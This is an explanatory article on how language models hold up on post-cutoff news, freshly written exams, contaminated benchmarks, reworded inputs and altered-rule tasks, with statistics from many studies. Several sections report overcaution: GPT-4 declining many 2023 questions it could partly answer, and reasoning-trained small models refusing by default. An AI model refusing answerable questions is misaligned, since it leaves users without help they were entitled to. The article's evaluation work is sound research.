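GPT-4's accuracy on the 2023 questions was less than half of GPT-3.5's because it refused about twice as many of them. When it did answer, it was right slightly more often, but its 4.4-point lead has a margin of error of about ±13 points, too wide to distinguish the two models on that measure. GPT-4 did give clearly fewer wrong answers, 19 compared with 52 for GPT-3.5.

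Which model did better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. GPT-3.5 then scores 117 − 52c and GPT-4 scores 53 − 19c, so GPT-4 scores higher when c is above about 1.9. GPT-3.5 is the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers. GPT-4 is better for someone who would act on them and for whom a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

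Accuracy when answering has its own weakness, which is that each model's refusals determine which questions count. GPT-4 answered only 72 of the 2023 questions, so it refused at least 97 of the 169 that GPT-3.5 answered. Even if GPT-3.5 got the other 72 right, it must have got at least 45 of those 97 right, or 46%, whereas blind guessing among four options would give 25%. Many of the refused questions could therefore be answered to some extent without knowledge of the news, so refusing was not always the best reply. Wang, Chen and colleagues also noticed that the models could infer some answers.

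When the models gave an answer, they were less accurate on questions from 2023 than on questions from 2020, by about 17 points for GPT-4 and 18 for GPT-3.5. These drops are larger than chance can explain. The obvious cause is missing knowledge, but the 2023 questions may also have been harder. The study can't rule this out because it didn't test those questions on a model whose training data covered early 2023.

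### What an "I don't know" option changes

Offering "I don't know" as an option made GPT-4 much more cautious, even on questions where it didn't need to be. On the 2020 questions, its refusals rose from 126 to 314, and it gave 46 fewer wrong answers and 142 fewer right ones. On the 2023 questions, it gave 15 fewer wrong answers and 28 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose for both sets, but the 2023 figure of 86.21% is based on only 29 answers.

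GPT-3.5, by contrast, refused slightly less often than before on the 2020 questions, and its wrong answers rose from 91 to 140. The extra option, meant to reveal the model's uncertainty, seems to have mostly disrupted its choices among the other options.

Refusals may also be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear. The examples printed in *DecodingTrust* begin with the date the question was asked. A model that has learned roughly when its training data ends could decline every question with a later date, whether or not it could answer. Detecting this would require a separate score for questions that carry a late date but need no recent knowledge, which the study does not have.

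### Small reasoning models on news from late 2025

GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 are long out of date. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, repeated the test on newer models to see whether training a model to reason changes how it handles questions it cannot answer. They compared ten reasoning models with five ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Their in-distribution questions date from 2023, within every model's training period, and their out-of-distribution questions date from 6 August to 31 December 2025.

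The reasoning models came from three training routes, and the averages differ sharply between them.

- **Instruction-tuned baselines** were 6.31% accurate on the 2023 questions and 5.22% on the 2025 ones, and refused 24.52% of the 2025 questions.
- **Reinforcement learning** gave 6.39% and 3.77%, with 16.66% refused in 2025.
- **Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning** gave near-zero accuracy in both periods. These models refused 73.55% of the 2023 questions and 77.39% of the 2025 ones.
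- **Distillation**, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger reasoning model, led to the fewest refusals of 2025 questions, at 8.15%.

A high refusal rate on recent news is useful only if the model answers older questions. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4's refusal rate rose by 58 percentage points between the 2020 and 2023 questions. The refusal rate of the models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning rose by less than four points between the 2023 and 2025 questions, a pattern Kini and colleagues describe as refusing by default. The models trained by reinforcement learning instead answered too often, giving answers scored as wrong to roughly 80% of the 2025 questions, compared with about 70% for the baselines.

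The accuracy figures tell us little about lost knowledge, because there was hardly any accuracy to lose. All the models are small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they had to produce the answer themselves, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could choose from a list. The main measure also requires an exact match, so a correct reply with an extra word counts as wrong. A model that scores 6% on news from within its training period cannot fall far on later news. (The overview figure in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* even labels accuracy on the 2023 questions "OOD robustness", although those are the in-distribution ones.)

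The training routes are also hard to compare because the models differ in size. The three models trained by reinforcement learning have at most 4 billion parameters, while each of the other groups includes models of up to 14 billion, so size could account for part of the difference in refusals. The study includes none of the largest reasoning models, so its results don't show how those models behave.

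### The same exam in a later year

The simplest way to test skills is to use an exam that gets new questions regularly. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) used the Chinese civil service exam in *GLoRE*, a collection of 12 logical reasoning datasets. An established dataset, LogiQA 2.0, contains translated multiple-choice questions from earlier years. After ChatGPT's release, the team collected another 1,354 questions in the same format from the 2022 exams and called the set LogiQA22.

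GPT-4 scored 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 and 58.49% on LogiQA22, a drop of nearly 14 points, which is far too large to be chance. Contamination could explain the drop, since the older questions had been online for years. But RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that the team fine-tuned themselves, dropped even more, from 48.76% to 33.22%, and so small a model is unlikely to have picked up the test questions in pretraining. This suggests that the 2022 questions are harder, or at least different from the ones on which RoBERTa was fine-tuned.

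Liu and colleagues later added reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 scored 76.22% on the old set and 71.63% on the new one, and QwQ-32B scored 85.70% and 86.30%. One way to use such results is to treat the later models as a control for difficulty. Both sets could have been in their training data, so any remaining gap should mostly reflect how hard the questions are:

(old score − new score) for the earlier model − (old score − new score) for the later model

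About 14 points of GPT-4's drop remain unexplained with QwQ-32B as the control, and about nine with DeepSeek R1. Neither figure measures GPT-4's contamination, because the later models are also better at reasoning, and a set that is harder for GPT-4 may be no harder for a stronger model. The later models' high scores are also ambiguous. QwQ-32B may have learned to solve such questions, or it may have trained on LogiQA22, which was no longer new when the model was trained.

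### Fresh grade-school mathematics

A better control is to make the new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM8k is a popular set of word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and solving them takes only basic arithmetic. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on a new set called GSM1k.

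Human writers saw three GSM8k problems with the same estimated number of steps and wrote an original problem to match. They were not allowed to use chatbots. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a further audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, and large numbers are harder for language models, so the team removed another 170 problems to make the answers in the two sets similar in size.

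They then checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both.

The first check is convincing. The second is less precise than it looks. With 14 people and the reported spread, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±0.8 problems, so GSM1k could be somewhat easier or somewhat harder than GSM8k. The third check adds almost nothing for GPT-2, because its largest version solved less than 1% of either set.

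The team tested 63 models, each with five solved examples from GSM8k's training part in the prompt. A selection of the results:

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
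| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Accuracy drops by more than two standard errors for 17 of the 63 models. Most of these are small or specialised, and the strongest models of 2024 lost little or no accuracy. Even the worst-affected models solved most of the new problems that their GSM8k scores predicted they would. Yi-6B-Chat kept more than four fifths of its accuracy.

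The prompt had a considerable effect on these results. The team ran a second version with examples from outside GSM8k and a different way of stating the answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while that of an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL changed most. With the standard prompt it scored 18.7% on GSM8k and 21.7% on GSM1k, so it seemed to do better on new problems. With the other prompt it scored 76.0% and 69.6%. The team's scoring program marks an answer as wrong if it is in an unexpected format, which probably explains the low scores with the standard prompt. Which model families lose accuracy was similar overall with both prompts, but the result for a single model may change with the prompt.

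All of these models are now outdated, and when the team tested them, the best models could already solve nearly all of GSM8k. GSM1k's freshness was also temporary, because the team promised to release the initially private questions by June 2025.

### Contamination and other reasons for a drop

If models do worse on GSM1k because they memorised GSM8k, the models with the largest drops should also find GSM8k's text the most predictable. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured this with the average log-probability that a model assigns to each character of the GSM8k test questions:

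(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here c is the number of characters in the text and p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The rank correlation between this quantity and the accuracy drop was 0.36, so the two are related, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

Math-Shepherd was an exception, with one of the largest drops even though the text was not especially predictable to it. The team suspects that information about GSM8k's solutions leaked through a second model, which scored individual reasoning steps during Math-Shepherd's training. The Llemma models were another exception, with minimal drops even though their training data is known to include a few GSM8k questions. Developers can also produce a drop without any leak, by collecting training problems that resemble a benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

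So the presence of test questions in training data is a poor measure of how much they helped. *DCR* (2025) estimates a contamination level for a model on a benchmark and reduces its score in proportion. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5% on GSM8k with an estimated contamination level of 36.1%, so its adjusted accuracy is 59.5 × (1 − 0.361) = 38.0%. This adjustment assumes that the model got more than a third of its right answers only because of contamination. But a model may well have seen problems it could have solved anyway, as the results for Llemma suggest, and no model in the GSM1k study lost close to 21 points.

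*ConStat* (2024) estimates how much a model's benchmark score is inflated, using only test results. It measures the gap between the model's scores on the benchmark and on related questions, then compares that gap with other models' gaps. If the related questions are simply harder, the other models should lose accuracy too. By this method, Qwen-1.5-72B-Instruct's score of 86.35% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, is inflated by about eight points. The method could miss a leak that affected all the models, since the gap would look normal.

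Researchers can remove most of this uncertainty by contaminating a model themselves. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) takes three open models and trains a clean version of each on general instructions and GSM8k's official training questions. It also makes contaminated versions using either the GSM8k test questions or a reworded copy with the same numbers and answers. The clean version shows what the model would have scored without the leak. One of the three, Pythia, has a public pretraining corpus, so anyone can check that it was clean to begin with. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a commercial model because they have no clean version of it.

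### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

When a benchmark's questions are dated, an evaluator can compare each model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Several studies found lower scores after the cutoff and interpreted the drop as a sign of contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that the drop can appear or disappear depending on how the questions are worded.

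Researchers collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn their theorems into 1,643 multi-step questions. Eight models from four developers then answered them without web access. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on papers from after the training cutoff, and in physics all eight models improved. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make for easier questions. If so, the easier questions could hide a real drop in performance.

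The team also took abstracts from the same collection of papers, removed some key terms and asked three of the models to fill the gaps. This time all three did worse on later papers, but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With about 2,000 gaps in total, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The evidence of a drop is stronger for an earlier set of mathematics papers, where GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

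The same thing happened with programming. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, but the clear drop disappeared after o4-mini reworded 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked. For multiple-choice questions about events on Wikipedia, rewording reduced GPT-4o mini's drop only from 7.6 to 5.0 points. This is expected because a model that never learned about an event won't know the answer however the question is worded.

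An experiment with OLMo 2, a model with public training data, suggests an explanation. The team chose 40 papers known to be in that data and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 documents for 77.5% of fill-in-the-gap questions but only 17.5% of generated questions. Answers apparently depend on memorised text far more when a question repeats the original wording than when a model has rewritten it. Zhang, Dev and colleagues add that the lack of a drop does not prove there was no contamination.

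*InteractBench* (2026) reports a similar test of six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on competitive programming problems. For each year, it gives the average share of problems released that year or later that the models solved on the first try. The averages change gradually, with no sudden fall.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because averaging over all problems from a given year onward makes a sudden drop look gradual. For example, if a model solves 60% of the problems from the first eight years of a ten-year set and 40% of those from the last two, with equally many problems each year, its average over all ten years is 56%. The average is 50% for problems from the seventh year onward, 46.7% from the eighth and 40% from the ninth, so a sudden 20-point drop looks like a steady decline. Separate scores for each year would show the drop, but they would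 still need to be compared with the scores of models that have a later training cutoff, in case the problems became harder in the ninth year.

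## Rewriting the input while keeping its meaning

Evaluators can take questions with known answers, change their spelling, style or dialect, check that each answer still holds, and compare a model's scores on the two versions. If they used new questions instead, they would have to show that these were no harder than the old ones. Rewriting removes much of that work because each rewritten question is paired with its original, so a drop in score can't come from one set happening to contain harder questions.

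The result depends heavily on checking that the original answers still hold after the rewrite. A rewrite changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), and should not change the distribution of answers given an input, P(y | x). If it also changes the meaning, the answer key is wrong for some items, and a model loses points for answering them correctly.

### Film reviews in biblical English

Wang, Chen and colleagues used this method in *DecodingTrust* because they could not know which common styles GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trained on. They took 872 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and rewrote each one in ten ways. Two of the rewrites altered single words, one by adding misspellings and extra spaces and the other by substituting Shakespearean vocabulary. For the other eight, a paraphrasing program rewrote the whole sentence as a tweet or in the style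 of Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry.

The program had two settings. At the milder one, it always chose the most probable next word. At the stronger one, it chose at random from the most probable words that together make up 60% of the probability, which moves the text closer to the target style and further from the original.

Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) print one of these sentences in all its versions in *aiXamine*, which describes a platform for testing the safety and robustness of language models. The sentence's writer concedes that a film has some humour and a few fanciful touches, then praises the film. The table shows part of each version and the zero-shot accuracy (in per cent) of the March 2023 models on all 872 sentences.

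| Rewrite | Part of the example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "the film is a refreshingly serious look at young women" | 88.65 | 94.38 |
| Misspellings | "the film is a refreshinly serius look at yung women" | 87.39 | 93.81 |
| Shakespearean words | "a refreshingly serious behold at young distaff" | 83.26 | 92.66 |
| Tweet, mild | "this film is a refreshingly serious look at young women" | 82.00 | 90.37 |
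| Tweet, strong | "this movie is a refreshing look at teenage girls" | 80.96 | 90.60 |
| Shakespeare, mild | "the film is a most refreshingly serious look at young women" | 80.05 | 89.11 |
| Shakespeare, strong | "'tis a soberly sad look on young women" | 64.56 | 83.14 |
| Bible, mild | "a few touches of the lace of the skirt" | 70.99 | 84.52 |
| Bible, strong | "For it is the film of a refreshingly serious look at young women" | 63.07 | 83.14 |
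| Poetry, mild | "the film's young ladies' view" | 68.58 | 86.01 |
| Poetry, strong | "see the film's cheeky view of female life" | 69.27 | 85.78 |

Misspellings had little effect. GPT-4 got five fewer sentences right than it did without them, and GPT-3.5 got eleven fewer, which could be chance. The biblical style at the stronger setting lowered scores the most, by 25.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.2 for GPT-4.

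Wang, Chen and colleagues included tweets for comparison because their style is common on the internet and so less likely to be out-of-distribution (OOD). Even the mild tweet versions lowered GPT-4's score by four points and GPT-3.5's by nearly seven. Unfamiliarity with tweets is unlikely to explain these drops. More likely, the paraphrasing program blurs or garbles some sentences whatever style it is imitating.

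### One drop, four measures

For the strong biblical version, the usual ways of stating a loss give quite different pictures.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on the originals | 99 | 49 |
| Wrong answers on the biblical version | 322 | 147 |
| Points lost | 25.6 | 11.2 |
| Share of accuracy lost | 28.9% | 11.9% |
| Growth in errors | 3.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 66.2% | 25.3% |

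GPT-4 is more than twice as robust as the other model when measured by points lost, but only about equally robust when measured by the proportional growth in errors, because it started with half as many errors.

The last row corrects for guessing. Tossing a coin gets half the sentences right, so only accuracy above 50% reflects any reading of the text. The corrected loss is

(A − B) / (A − 0.5)

By this measure, GPT-3.5 lost two thirds of its ability to tell praise from criticism, and GPT-4 lost a quarter. The usual measure, the percentage of accuracy lost, understates the damage because a model with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, still appears to have most of its skill.

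The better measure depends on the job. Points lost gives the number of extra mistakes to expect, about 26 per hundred sentences with one model and 11 with the other. The growth in errors matters to someone who has planned for a certain amount of correction, because they would need three times as much with either model.

The corrected loss matters to anyone who counts many labels to judge whether opinion is favourable overall. If a model mislabels praise and criticism equally often, the lead of positive over negative labels shrinks to 2B − 1 times its true size, where B is the share of sentences labelled correctly. Rewriting the input lowers that factor from 77% to 26% for GPT-3.5 and from 89% to 66% for GPT-4. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, an analyst would need about nine times as many sentences with GPT-3.5, and fewer than twice as many with GPT-4, to detect the same lead as reliably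 as before.

### Whether the sentiment survives

Wang, Chen and colleagues call their paraphrasing methods "semantic preserving", but their account of the test doesn't mention having people relabel the rewritten sentences. The example gives reason to doubt that the methods always preserve meaning. The strong Shakespearean version turns the praise into "soberly sad", which a careful reader might well label negative, and the mild poetry version breaks off before it makes any judgement. In another case from *DecodingTrust*, a sentence about people with "family trauma" becomes one about people whose families have been "maimed", which changes the facts but probably not the sentiment.

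The scores themselves limit how common such damage can be. Suppose that a share d of the rewritten sentences lost their sentiment completely, so that a model can only guess their labels, and that it does as well as before on the rest. Then

B = (1 − d) · A + d · 0.5

and solving for d gives (A − B) / (A − 0.5), which is the loss corrected for guessing. Damaged sentences could therefore explain GPT-4's whole drop if they made up 25% of the biblical set. To explain GPT-3.5's drop, they would have to make up 66%.

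The second figure, 66%, is impossible because both models read the same sentences. If 66% of the labels were guesswork, even a perfect reader would average only 67%, and GPT-4 scored 83%. A perfect reader would average 83% if about 34% of the labels were damaged, so that is roughly the upper limit. If that much damage affected easy and hard sentences alike, it would lower GPT-3.5's score by about 13 points, so at least half of GPT-3.5's loss would reflect a real weakness. GPT-4's loss may come entirely from bad paraphrases.

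An experiment that added solved examples to the prompt supports the same conclusion. Eight examples in biblical style raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63.1% to 71.3%, while eight in the original style raised it only to 65.0%. Solved examples can't restore a sentiment that a sentence has lost, so GPT-3.5 must have been failing on some sentences that still conveyed their sentiment. GPT-4 gained only 1.5 percentage points from the biblical examples.

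GPT-3.5 may also have had a problem that has little to do with old-fashioned English. It averaged 75.0% over the ten rewrites, and four of the six small open models that Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested did better, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters at 81.1%. It seems unlikely that all four handled biblical prose better than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may have given some replies that were neither "positive" nor "negative", as another team had already seen a closely related model do.

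### Sixty-six ways to alter a text

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested text-davinci-003 in March 2023 on about 116,000 items from 21 datasets. They altered the texts with 66 transformations from the TextFlint toolkit and averaged the results over three prompts per dataset. On long film reviews, the model sometimes answered "neutral" although the prompt allowed only two labels, and it did so more often when given more demonstrations. They suspect that the model's training had included sentiment tasks with three labels.

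Their abstract reports performance drops of up to 35.74% in natural language inference and 43.59% in sentiment analysis. The first figure is in percentage points. It matches a fall from 73.66% to 37.92% on one inference dataset after TextFlint inserted an extra sentence, which left the model only slightly above the 33% of blind guessing among three answers. (Some other drops in the same tables are larger.)

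The sentiment figure comes from a task in which the model must identify the reviewer's opinion of one feature, such as a restaurant's food. One transformation reverses the opinions of the other features and leaves that one unchanged. Zero-shot accuracy on restaurant reviews fell from 91.6% to 47.9%, so the model was often influenced by opinions it should have ignored. That is a serious fault, but the transformation also changes the review's meaning. On whole film reviews, zero-shot accuracy fell by at most about two points under changes that included double negatives, swapped names and added plot summaries.

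Other transformations deliberately change the correct answer. In a dataset of sentence pairs that mean the same thing, TextFlint replaced numbers so that the pairs no longer matched. A fine-tuned BERT model, a small language model from 2018, fell from 91% to zero, apparently because it kept labeling every pair equivalent. text-davinci-003 rose from 75% to 94%. A rise like that shows that a model responds to changes that affect the answer, but not that it ignores changes that don't. Averaging all 66 transformations into one robustness score would therefore mix two different abilities.

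Back-translation, which translates a question into another language and back, is the transformation closest to a pure rewrite. On SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, it lowered text-davinci-003's F1 score by 7.5 points when the model was given three demonstrations. Seven fine-tuned models lost between 7.2 and 8.5 points. Because such different models lost almost the same amount, the procedure most likely damaged some of the questions, though the models could also share a weakness.

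### The same rewrites on models from 2024 and 2025

Deniz and colleagues repeated the film-review rewrite test on newer models. The table compares four of them with the original GPT-4. The two studies may have worded their prompts differently, so small differences in the results mean little.

| Rewrite | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok 3 | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
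| Misspellings | 93.81 | 92.89 | 93.58 | 94.50 | 91.97 |
| Tweet, strong | 90.60 | 89.56 | 90.83 | 90.83 | 88.65 |
| Shakespeare, strong | 83.14 | 82.34 | 84.52 | 85.21 | 82.00 |
| Bible, strong | 83.14 | 81.31 | 83.60 | 83.49 | 80.05 |
| Poetry, strong | 85.78 | 85.78 | 87.39 | 86.93 | 83.60 |
| Average of all ten | 87.91 | 86.95 | 88.62 | 88.86 | 86.23 |

The four newer models do not have the weakness that GPT-3.5 showed in 2023. Each scores at least 11 points above GPT-3.5's average, and at least 17 points above GPT-3.5 on the strong biblical version. But none is clearly better than the first GPT-4. On the biblical sentences, five models from four companies score between 80% and 84%, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

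Two years of progress would normally improve the scores. The lack of improvement suggests that the models have reached the test's ceiling because many of the remaining "errors" are sentences whose labels no longer fit. If so, the biblical set can still identify weak models but can't distinguish between strong ones. Having people relabel a few hundred of the sentences would settle the question.

The table in *aiXamine* leaves out the scores on the original sentences, so readers can't calculate an accuracy drop from these results. Deniz and colleagues may well have those scores, since they describe a dataset of 9,592 sentences, which matches 872 originals plus ten rewrites of each.

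Two of the downloadable models also appear to have been scored on fewer sentences than the four models above. The percentages for those four all correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 872, while those for Llama 3.1 8B fit a total of 766 and those for a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fit only 91. These totals are inferred from the published percentages, and the study doesn't explain why they differ. If the missing sentences were ones that a model had trouble with, its score is not comparable with a score on all 872.

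The small distilled model averages just 14%. Random guessing would score about 50%, and to choose the wrong label 86% of the time, a model would have to distinguish the classes well but reverse the labels. Most of the model's replies were therefore probably unusable, for instance because they were in the wrong format. Deniz and colleagues interpret the low scores of such models as evidence that distillation can harm OOD robustness, but a failure to answer in the required form would produce the same scores.

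### Turning up the severity

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tests models at increasing levels of distortion, whereas a single rewrite tests only one. The study used a language model to produce variants of 100 grade-school math problems from GSM8k, covering seven types of change at five levels of severity. Six types are meant to keep the answer the same: paraphrase, typing noise, altered formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and added instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable.

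Golsefid also checked the variants, a step that the description of the *DecodingTrust* test doesn't mention. Depending on the family of variants, automatic checks tested whether the numbers were intact, whether the new text still implied the old one, and whether any added material was irrelevant. They rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates, or 21%. Some rejections were unrelated to meaning, but the rate suggests that evaluators should read a language model's rewrites before trusting them. The checks also relied partly on language models, and Golsefid leaves a comparison with human judgements to future work.

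Severity is also measured after the fact. For paraphrases, noise and most other families, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

magnitude = 1 − 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. A variant requested at level 3 that measures as level 2 counts as level 2. Golsefid then computes two summary figures. Stability is accuracy with each item weighted by its magnitude, so an item with 40% of its text changed counts four times as much as one with 10% changed. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own score on the unaltered problems.

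The table gives the stability scores, with the collapse point in brackets where there is one.

| Perturbation | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (level 2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
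| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (level 1) | 0.729 |
| Padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (level 3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (level 5) | 0.740 (level 5) | 0.692 (level 2) | 0.561 (level 4) |

Paraphrases, noise and formatting now cause almost no loss for o4-mini, a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least on easy arithmetic. The remaining differences are small enough to be chance on 100 problems. Noise still hurts Phi-4-mini, a small model that can run on a personal computer. GPT-4o mini handles noise, but irrelevant sentences at the lowest level hurt it. None of the four was among the strongest models by August 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the newest ones.

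Strong models can have a much larger relative increase in errors than weak ones before they reach the collapse point. o4-mini starts at 98%, so its accuracy can fall to 78.4% before it counts as collapsed, and by then its errors have grown almost elevenfold. Phi-4-mini's errors need to grow by only about half. A blank entry in the collapse column therefore means only that a model has kept at least four fifths of its accuracy, which may be far too little for someone who chose it because it was almost always right.

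The study's headline curve, averaged over all families, shows o4-mini falling from 0.98 on the unaltered problems to 0.65 at level 5, and the other models falling to between 0.41 and 0.46. Most of that fall comes from changes other than rewording. Level 5 also includes the strongest conflicting instructions, some of them presented as commands from an administrator, and problems with an impossible premise, for which the right response is to object.

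On these unanswerable problems, all four models identified missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, flagged it 47% of the time.

The set-up may explain some of this. The prompt told the models to finish with a number, which discourages objections, although they could still point out missing information. GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, also scored the replies. Still, a gap between more than 90% and less than 10% is too wide for a slightly biased judge to explain, and a test that scored only answerable problems would have missed it.

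## Changing the problem so that a remembered answer no longer works

Changing a question's spelling or style does not change its answer, so a model that has memorised the question can still get it right by recalling the answer. To rule this out, an evaluator has to change the problem itself, for example by changing the prices in a shopping bill that the model must add up. The new prices should barely reduce the model's accuracy if it knows how to add up a bill, but should reduce it a lot if it relies on bills it has memorised.

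Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, write a task as a function:

y = f_w(x)

Here x is the input, y is the correct answer, and w is the set of rules people normally take for granted, such as counting in tens. An evaluator can change x by putting in new numbers or change w by altering a rule, and either change usually makes the old answer wrong. The evaluator can also present the same problem in an unfamiliar form. The old answer is then still correct, and recall fails only if the model doesn't recognise the problem.

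All three methods work only if the changed problem is no harder than the original. Most of the disagreement about the results is over whether that is true.

### One problem in three versions

In one math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 190. Replacing the first two numbers with a and b turns the problem into a template whose answer is a + b + 2a. If a is 31 and b is 45, the answer is 138, so a model that answers 190 from memory is wrong. A program can generate any number of such versions and compute the answer to each.

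Another version restores the original numbers and adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the total is still 190. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) prints replies to this version from Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

That mistake looks like a recalled habit rather than a recalled answer, since school problems seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't use. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that similar problems in the training data required subtraction.

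### Altered rules

Wu and colleagues tested four models on 11 tasks with altered rules. The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. In base 9, 5 + 6 is one nine plus two, so 45 + 36 is 82, not 81 as in base ten. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when told to reason step by step.

| Base | No solved examples | 16 solved examples |
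|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

A model could fail simply because it overlooked the instruction about the base. To check this, the team also asked which number comes after a given one, an easy question whose answer depends on the base. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in base 9, so it was mostly following the instruction.

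Comparing bases 8 and 9 is more informative than comparing 9 and 10. Adding in base 8 is no easier in principle than adding in base 9, but programmers use base 8 and almost nobody uses base 9. GPT-4 was nearly 22 points more accurate in base 8, which suggests that the gap comes from familiarity rather than difficulty. However, giving GPT-4 sixteen examples cut the gap between bases 9 and 10 from 60 points to about 12. Sixteen examples are very unlikely to have taught it addition from scratch, so it must already have had much of the skill without using it.

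In another task, the models judged whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% with the standard starting position to 53.6% with the swapped one, which removed 90% of its lead over guessing. Yet it answered every question about the new starting squares correctly.

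Wu and colleagues concede that some altered tasks may be harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10. When asked to recall notes from a famous melody in an unusual key, a model might recall the tune in its usual key and then shift it, as musicians often do, which adds a step. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, partly because models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too. All four models date from the first half of 2023, so the figures are out of date.

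### New numbers, and what counts as a drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems that GSM1k later imitated. They generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers, to make 50 test sets of 100 problems. The models received eight solved examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
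|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

New numbers cost the smaller models up to about eight points here and GPT-4o nothing. (The full results include a 24-point drop for the base version of Gemma 7B. It is probably a copying error, because that model's score on the new versions is identical to that of the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B, which did 17 points worse on the originals.)

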